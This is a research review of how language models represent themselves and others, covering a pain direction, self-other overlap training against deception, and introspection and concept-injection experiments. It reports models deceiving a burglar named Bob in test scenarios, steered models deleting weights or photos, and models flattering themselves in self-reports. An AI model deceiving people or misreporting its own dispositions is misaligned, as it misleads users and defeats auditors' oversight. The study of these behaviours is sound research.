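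The self-index can't be a present-speaker code of this kind, at least on the words of the message. A message's author is always the present speaker while the message is in progress, so a present-speaker code would look the same in both roles. The two results are compatible if a model marks roles but uses the same emotion codes for everyone. However, they come from different models, and nobody has shown both in the same one.

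In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) report a result that looks more specific to the model. In each of 25 open models, they averaged the activity for sentences about several kinds of pain and subtracted the average for controls such as fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. They then tested the resulting direction on 420 short conversations. These included conversations in which the user mistreated the model, for example by insulting it or repeatedly rejecting its work, and others in which the user was suffering.

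The table gives average activity along three directions, in standard deviations from the mean of all the conversations in that model.

| Direction | Harm aimed at the model | User suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 |

In all 25 models, activity along the pain direction was higher when harm was aimed at the model. Wording doesn't fully explain the difference. When users aimed the same insults at themselves ("I'm an idiot" instead of "You're an idiot"), the rise in activity above neutral conversations was about half as large. Kind words addressed to the model scored near zero, so being addressed as "you" isn't enough to cause the rise.

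As Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge, their test still can't distinguish the model's own pain from the pain of whoever speaks next. They measure activity just before the model's reply, when the model is the next speaker. The pattern also appeared in base models, which developers haven't yet trained to play an Assistant. That fits the idea that the pattern tracks the next speaker's pain, as do Sofroniew and colleagues' findings, which would lead one to expect a code for the next speaker's state. Oddly, a user's migraine or broken arm produced the lowest pain score of all 21 categories, below casual chat.

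With the pain direction added, three fine-tuned models chose buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without it. The researchers interpret this more as a breakdown in harm avoidance than as an attempt to escape pain. The direction didn't make the models protect themselves, and its effect didn't depend on whose weights would be deleted.

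A model's representation of who is speaking may be more specific to the Assistant. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare a model answering as the Assistant, playing an assigned persona and writing a story. The personas kept a core of features associated with the Assistant and added their own differences in later layers. Characters in a story lacked that core. This suggests that a model still partly represents the Assistant when it speaks as a pirate, but not when it writes about one. The boundary isn't fixed, because the Assistant sometimes drifted into the mode that marks roleplay and stories without being asked.

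### Training the difference away

Some researchers want to reduce the difference between how a model represents itself and how it represents others, hoping this will make it less likely to deceive others. AE Studio's *Self-Other Overlap* introduced a method that trains a model to have similar internal activity when it reasons about itself and about others, while preserving its performance.

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried this on three language models. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in who is involved. One says that "you" want to steal an item and asks which room you would suggest to yourself. The other says that Bob wants to steal it and asks which room you would suggest to Bob. Fine-tuning then reduces:

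L = mean of (A_self − A_other)²

A_self and A_other are the outputs of one attention layer for the two prompts.

In the main test, the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. Both want an expensive object, and only the model knows which room it is in. Bob asks where it is, and the model deceives him if it points to the room with a cheap object instead. Two further scenarios, a treasure hunt and an escape room, differ more from the training prompts. Before training, all three models deceived Bob at least 98.8% of the time in those two scenarios.

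| Model | Before | Told to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, after | Escape room, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% | 0.5% |

These effects were large, and in the bigger models they carried over to new situations. Scores on a general test of conversation and reasoning hardly changed for Mistral and fell by about 5% for the other two.

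In an earlier workshop version of the experiment, Carauleanu and colleagues trained only Mistral and matched its final outputs instead of the activity at one layer. Deception in the main test fell from 95.2% to 15.9%. In that version, deception fell from 98.4% to 57.8% in the treasure hunt, but only from 100% to 94.6% in the escape room. For the smallest model, the training method seems to heavily affect which other scenarios also show less deception.

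It is less clear that a change in the self-other difference caused the improvement. In Gemma, deception fell by more than 90 points, but the average difference between self and other activity stayed at 0.527 in the layers the researchers measured first. They found a reduction, from 11 to 7.67, only when they measured the attention layers, the kind they had trained.

There is also a simpler explanation. A model whose goal is to get an object will name the room that contains it when asked to suggest a room to itself. Training the model's internal activity on the Bob prompt to match its activity on the "yourself" prompt therefore teaches it to give Bob the same answer, which happens to be the honest one. The method was compared only with asking the model to be honest. Ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers would be a fairer comparison and would show whether matching the internal activity adds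 anything.

**Two moving agents.** In a second experiment, a blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal. A red agent doesn't, so it follows the blue one. The researchers rewarded the blue agent for luring the red agent to the false landmark, then continued training with an extra loss:

L = mean of (A_self − A_other)² + mean of (v − v₀)²

A_self is the blue agent's activity when the red agent is out of sight, and A_other is its activity in the same situation with the red agent in view. The second term keeps the blue agent's velocity v close to v₀, its velocity before this training, so that it doesn't lose its abilities. After this training, the blue agent mostly behaved like one that had never had a reason to deceive, even though the reward for deception remained.

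However, "self" here means only that nobody else is nearby. Making the two kinds of activity more similar trains the agent to act as if the red agent weren't there, and an agent that ignores the red agent can't lure it anywhere. The same problem affects the researchers' proposal to detect deceptive agents by their low overlap. This method separated their honest and deceptive agents perfectly given at least 500 episodes, but their honest agent just walked to the goal. An agent that slowed down to help the red agent along would also react to its presence, and might look deceptive by this measure.

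An assistant needs to distinguish itself from its user, so that when the user wants coffee, it gets coffee for the user and not for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues checked whether their training had removed this distinction by asking the trained models where Bob believed an object was, when Bob and the model had seen it in different places. Mistral and Gemma were right every time, and CalmeRys was right 95.2% of the time. So the training changed how the models treated one kind of request without removing the distinction in general, and the models kept the knowledge they would need to deceive someone.

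A smaller self-other difference at one layer is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the network. As in Jiang's experiments with deleted directions, the right check is to train new probes on several layers after the fine-tuning and test whether they can still distinguish self from other.

Extending this training could be risky. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest that future versions could use the "assistant" and "user" tags themselves as the self and the other. In Li and colleagues' equation, that would bring the Assistant and User versions of a message closer together and shrink u. The effects might resemble those of Li and colleagues' removal edit. Models that lost their values along these directions stopped claiming their own messages, and gpt-oss-120b took the wrong part in every game. Such a model might also be more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions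 in a document and the model follows them as though they came from its user. Asking a model who wrote each message, and having it play the secret-number game, before and after the training would show whether it had become more honest towards Bob but more confused about which messages were its own.

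## Does a model know things about itself that an outside observer cannot?

Language models have some information about themselves that other models can't recover, but researchers have found it only on certain tasks, and the advantage is usually small. Most of what models report about their own behaviour would describe AI assistants in general equally well.

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for the special way people know their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice without having to observe their own behavior. A language model has privileged access if it has information about itself that an equally informed outside observer lacks.

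An auditor needs to know where a model's expectations about itself come from. Suppose a probe finds that a model expects to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. If the model inferred this from what it knows about assistants in general, the probe is reading a general description that the model applies to itself, and it will miss the unusual habits that the auditor most needs to catch.

### Predicting oneself and being predicted

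The basic test is to give two models the same information about one of them and have both predict what that one will do. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models on examples of the first model's behaviour, then asked both how the first would respond to new prompts, for example what the second character of its answer would be. The first model's predictions were more accurate. They also stayed accurate after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour, which memorising its old behaviour wouldn't explain. The method failed on long outputs and on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

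A model could pass this test without representing itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that the result also fits a model that simulates its own processing. It could work out its answer to the hypothetical prompt and then pick out that answer's second character. The second model can't work out the first model's answer this way because it is a different network.

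Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that similar models predict each other well, and no model is more similar to A than A itself. They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, S₁ and S₂, of which only one was grammatical. A model's direct preference is the difference in log probability it gives them:

D = ln P(S₁) − ln P(S₂)

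Its stated preference, M, is the corresponding difference between the answers "1" and "2" when a prompt asks which sentence is better, averaged over both sentence orders. If a model had privileged access, its M would match its own D better than the D of a near-twin, such as a model that differs only in the random numbers that started its training. Song and colleagues found no such advantage on 294 pairs, or in a second experiment on predicting words. Even within a model, M and D matched weakly, with correlations of at most 0.25.

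Comparing a model with its near-twin is a strict test, because the more alike the two are, the less advantage the model can have in predicting itself. An exact copy would predict it equally well. But the strictness of the test can't fully explain the result, because even unrelated models had correlations only about 0.03 lower. The better defence of Binder and colleagues is that they trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues did not.

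Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation. They asked models to judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. The models did this no better for themselves than for other models. This result is weak evidence about whether models have access to their internal states, because the sampling software applies the temperature after the network has finished its calculation, and the network can learn about it only from the text.

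### A theory of assistants in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested behaviour that an auditor would care about. They ran nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, through nine evaluations of behaviours such as sycophancy, reward hacking and lying under pressure. They then asked how often each behaviour would occur in each situation, and correlated the predictions with what the models had done.

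| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

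The last two rows have an advantage because they average over several models, which cancels out some noise. A fairer comparison is between how well a model's answers fit its own behaviour and how well they fit other models' behaviour. They fit its own only 0.02 better.

These results would mean little if all models behaved alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the behaviour was specific to each model:

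specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, the share is 0.44. The share ranged from about 0.04 for general capability to about 0.97 for agents' compliance with policies. In the two policy evaluations, models' answers about themselves predicted their behaviour better than their answers about AI agents in general, by 0.20. This advantage may not reflect self-knowledge, because other models' answers about themselves predicted the behaviour about as well. The models saw only the opening situation of long interactions, so even a model with a good self-model might have predicted poorly.

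*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for privileged access without special training. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks that a model must do without reasoning first. The model predicts a given word of its own reply, predicts its eventual choice in an ethical dilemma, identifies which of five phrasings of a question led to its reply, or guesses a secret word from clues written by a copy of itself. Models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them on average (p = 0.021).

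Beating an average of other models is easier than beating a near-twin, so similarity could explain this advantage too. Two copies of a model can succeed at the clue game without self-knowledge if they make the same associations. The dilemma result is harder to dismiss, because GPT-5.2's quick predictions of what it would choose after reasoning were closer to its real choices than its quick answers to the dilemmas were. Naphade and colleagues examined a similar effect in another model and found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more evenly over the text. They suspect that this leads to a more careful analysis. If so, asking for a prediction may have improved GPT-5.2's answers without drawing on knowledge of its own habits.

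### Whether its next answer will be right

Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran the same comparison with linear probes trained to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One probe read that model's activity at the end of the question, before it answered. Others made the same prediction about the first model by reading the activity of different models processing the same question.

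On the full test sets, a model's own activity did not reliably predict that model better than other models' activity did. Gemma's activity was somewhat better than other models' at predicting Gemma, but it was usually also the best outside predictor of the other models, so Gemma may simply represent questions well.

The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe on another model's activity can do well by detecting whether that other model will be right. Ashuach and colleagues kept the same probes but scored them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The table gives the AUROC of the probe on a model's own activity minus that of the best probe on another model's activity, averaged over layers. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

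| Model answering | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | Mintaka (facts) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.034* | +0.025* | +0.023 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.018* | +0.020* | +0.032* | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.015* | +0.015* | +0.016 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | +0.022* | +0.015* | 0.000 | −0.009 |

This pattern makes sense because whether a model remembers who wrote a novel depends on its own training, while a difficult equation is likely to be difficult for any similar model. The advantage also appeared only after roughly the first quarter of the layers, as one would expect if it came from retrieving facts.

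However, the probes predicted poorly on these questions. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the published figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 using its own activity and 0.50, equivalent to guessing, using the best outside source. At the best layers, the figures were about 0.56 and 0.48. The test also exaggerates the gap. If another model's activity indicates that the other model will succeed, a probe on that activity will tend to predict success for Gemma too, which is always wrong on these questions. The gap therefore reflects both the useful information in Gemma's activity and the errors introduced by the other model's. Still, on factual questions, every model's own activity predicted its success better than outside sources did, which is good evidence that the activity holds something specific to each model.

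Ashuach and colleagues did not change the models' activity to test whether the models use this information, but they suggest doing so as a next step. If shifting Gemma's activity towards the pattern that predicts a wrong answer made the model decline to answer, the signal would count as part of a self-model.

### Can a model's report stand in for a probe?

Asking a model about its internal state is much easier than training a probe. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether the answers depend on that state by planting known concepts in the activity of Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey recorded a model's activity for the request "Tell me about {word}" and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a vector for the concept. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activity, added the vector and asked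 whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, which makes a false-alarm rate above about 3% unlikely. The injected concept appeared nowhere in the text, so the model couldn't have read it there. The vectors also didn't make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions. But when Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the concept.

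Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the comparator that checks a sensation against an efference copy. He put an irrelevant word, "bread", in the Assistant's turn and asked the model whether it had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. When he also added the "bread" vector to the model's activity before that word, the model said it had meant to write the word. Unlike the self-index, which marks whatever stands in the Assistant's role, this judgement depended on the model's earlier internal activity.

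**Noticing without knowing what.** Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The table gives rates at the best layer for each measure and excludes incoherent answers.

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
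| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Wrong guesses were generally unrelated to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On this view, a model names the concept correctly because the injection makes it more likely to talk about that concept.

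The injection also made Qwen answer "yes" to some very odd questions. At one setting, it did so in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either, so a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't fully explain those reports at that setting. At many other layers, though, it was just as likely to report an injection in *another* model as in itself.

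Singh and colleagues questioned whether models detect injections specifically. They added trials that left the model's internal activity unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had distinguished injections from ordinary trials, often labelled these trials as injections too. The models still couldn't separate the two kinds of interference when they were given "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer.

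They also re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activity. In one, the labels recorded how strongly a model held to a fact that its prompt contradicted. Classifiers that saw only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted the labels as well as the models did, or better. Success in that experiment therefore doesn't require access to anything internal. Probes have the same problem, since they can also succeed by using information from the raw input.

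Neither critique refutes all of Lindsey's result. Lederman and Mahowald count it as introspection when a system detects a disturbance in its own state, even if it can't identify the content or source. Singh and colleagues also require one of the system's states to represent another. Their counterexample is a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeds a threshold. The rule would be reliable, but it wouldn't monitor anything in their sense. They couldn't test Claude, whose success rate is based on naming the concept as well as detecting the disturbance. Whether or not it counts as introspection, detecting a disturbance without identifying its content is of limited use to an auditor who wants to know an agent's goal.

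Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a probe with the model's own reports on the same trials. They gave OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activity on one of them, and asked it which sentence it was. Guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time.

| Stage of training | Linear probe | Model's answer |
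|---|---|---|
| 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

An auditor who relied on the early model's answers would have missed information that was almost perfectly readable. Accuracy also depended on the injection layer, falling to 37.7% in the finished model when the researchers injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

The probe's score has its own weakness, because the probe reached 37.2% even on the untrained network, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. A large disturbance evidently leaves traces throughout any network of this design. Reporting its location may therefore be easy, and that ability may not carry over to reporting goals or reasons. There is some evidence that it carries over to other internal signals. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that components that detect injected anomalies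 also help report naturally arising signals, although the transfer was only moderate.

**Reports that follow the examples.** *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), a workshop paper, asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters what they would say if researchers pushed their activity towards, for example, joy. The prompt included example answers, some of which came from a different push, such as one towards anger. The paper compares a report R with real answers under each push:

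pull = overlap(R, wrong answer) − overlap(R, right answer)

Without examples, the pull toward wrong answers was slightly negative in all three models, so their reports were a little closer to the right answers. With four wrong examples, it rose to between +0.03 and +0.11. Labelling the examples correctly brought it back to about zero. The effect was small, at most about 14% of the possible range. It is also weaker evidence about introspection than the title suggests, because the reporting model was never in the state it was asked to describe. It had nothing internal to consult, so it could reasonably rely on the examples. But an auditor who asks an agent how it would behave is asking the same kind of question, and the answer may depend on the rest of the prompt.

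The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks but is neither universal nor reliable. A model's report about itself can therefore help suggest what to investigate, but it can't replace a probe.

### Dispositions and self-models

A model's behavioural tendencies are distinct from its representation of itself. A model may regularly take risks without representing itself as a risk-taker, or even while representing itself as cautious. The research agenda *On the functional self of LLMs* focuses on the tendencies. It uses "functional self" to mean a persistent cluster of values, preferences and tendencies, whereas Li and colleagues used the term for a model's ability to recognise its own role.

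The agenda describes three possibilities. A model may have a lasting character that differs from the Assistant it plays, it may have fully become the Assistant, or it may have only a collection of roles. One proposed test would measure how much fine-tuning it takes to remove each trait, without asking the model anything, on the assumption that the traits hardest to remove are the most central. The agenda also includes the possibility that a model's self-model might have no effect on its behaviour.

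Models can sometimes describe dispositions that training gave them. Song and colleagues recount an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then described their own code as insecure. Song and colleagues suspect that earlier training text already linked such code with descriptions of it as insecure. That explanation doesn't work for another experiment, which Singh and colleagues describe. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh the features of a choice by randomly generated amounts, which no earlier text could have contained, and the models reported those amounts accurately. The models may have stored this knowledge during training instead of observing their own processing, but stored knowledge is enough for a self-model.

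Self-descriptions can also be out of date. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour, the training changed that behaviour, so the models' reports partly described how they behaved before it. The reports were also flattering, in that models gave rates of harmful behaviours 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. We can't tell from the reports alone whether the models represent themselves too favourably or represent themselves correctly but report something else.

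An inspector could separate these cases by comparing behaviour, reports and probe results. The test again needs an unusual agent, such as one that takes the risky option 80% of the time when similar agents take it 30% of the time.

| Probe for the agent's expectation about itself | Agent's report | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | Accurate self-model |
| 30% | 30% | Inaccurate self-model, perhaps a general model of agents |
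| 80% | 30% | Accurate self-model, misleading report |
| 30% | 80% | The probe has failed, or the report draws on other information |

A probe trained on the agent's own choices could end up detecting the disposition that causes those choices instead of the model's expectations about them. The inspector could instead describe many other agents to the model, train a probe to read how often the model expects each to take risks, and then apply that probe while the model considers its own next choice. This works only if the model represents expectations about itself and others in a similar way, so a failure would be hard to interpret.

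An inspector can also use a model's behaviour to test its account of why it did something. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that Gemma-3-27B misstated the output of a short function in 26 of 30 replies. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. An inspector can ask the model beforehand whether renaming would change its answer, then rename the parameters and check. Reading the model's internal activity won't necessarily give better predictions than reading the transcript. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders did not help another model predict the effects of edits like this one.

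If the probe and the agent's report agree with each other but not with its behaviour, the inspector can edit the agent's expectation about itself. An edit that changes both its reports and its choices would show that the inaccurate self-model helps control the agent. If only the reports change, the agent is closer to the kind Byrnes describes, whose beliefs about its own motives have little connection to what causes its behaviour.
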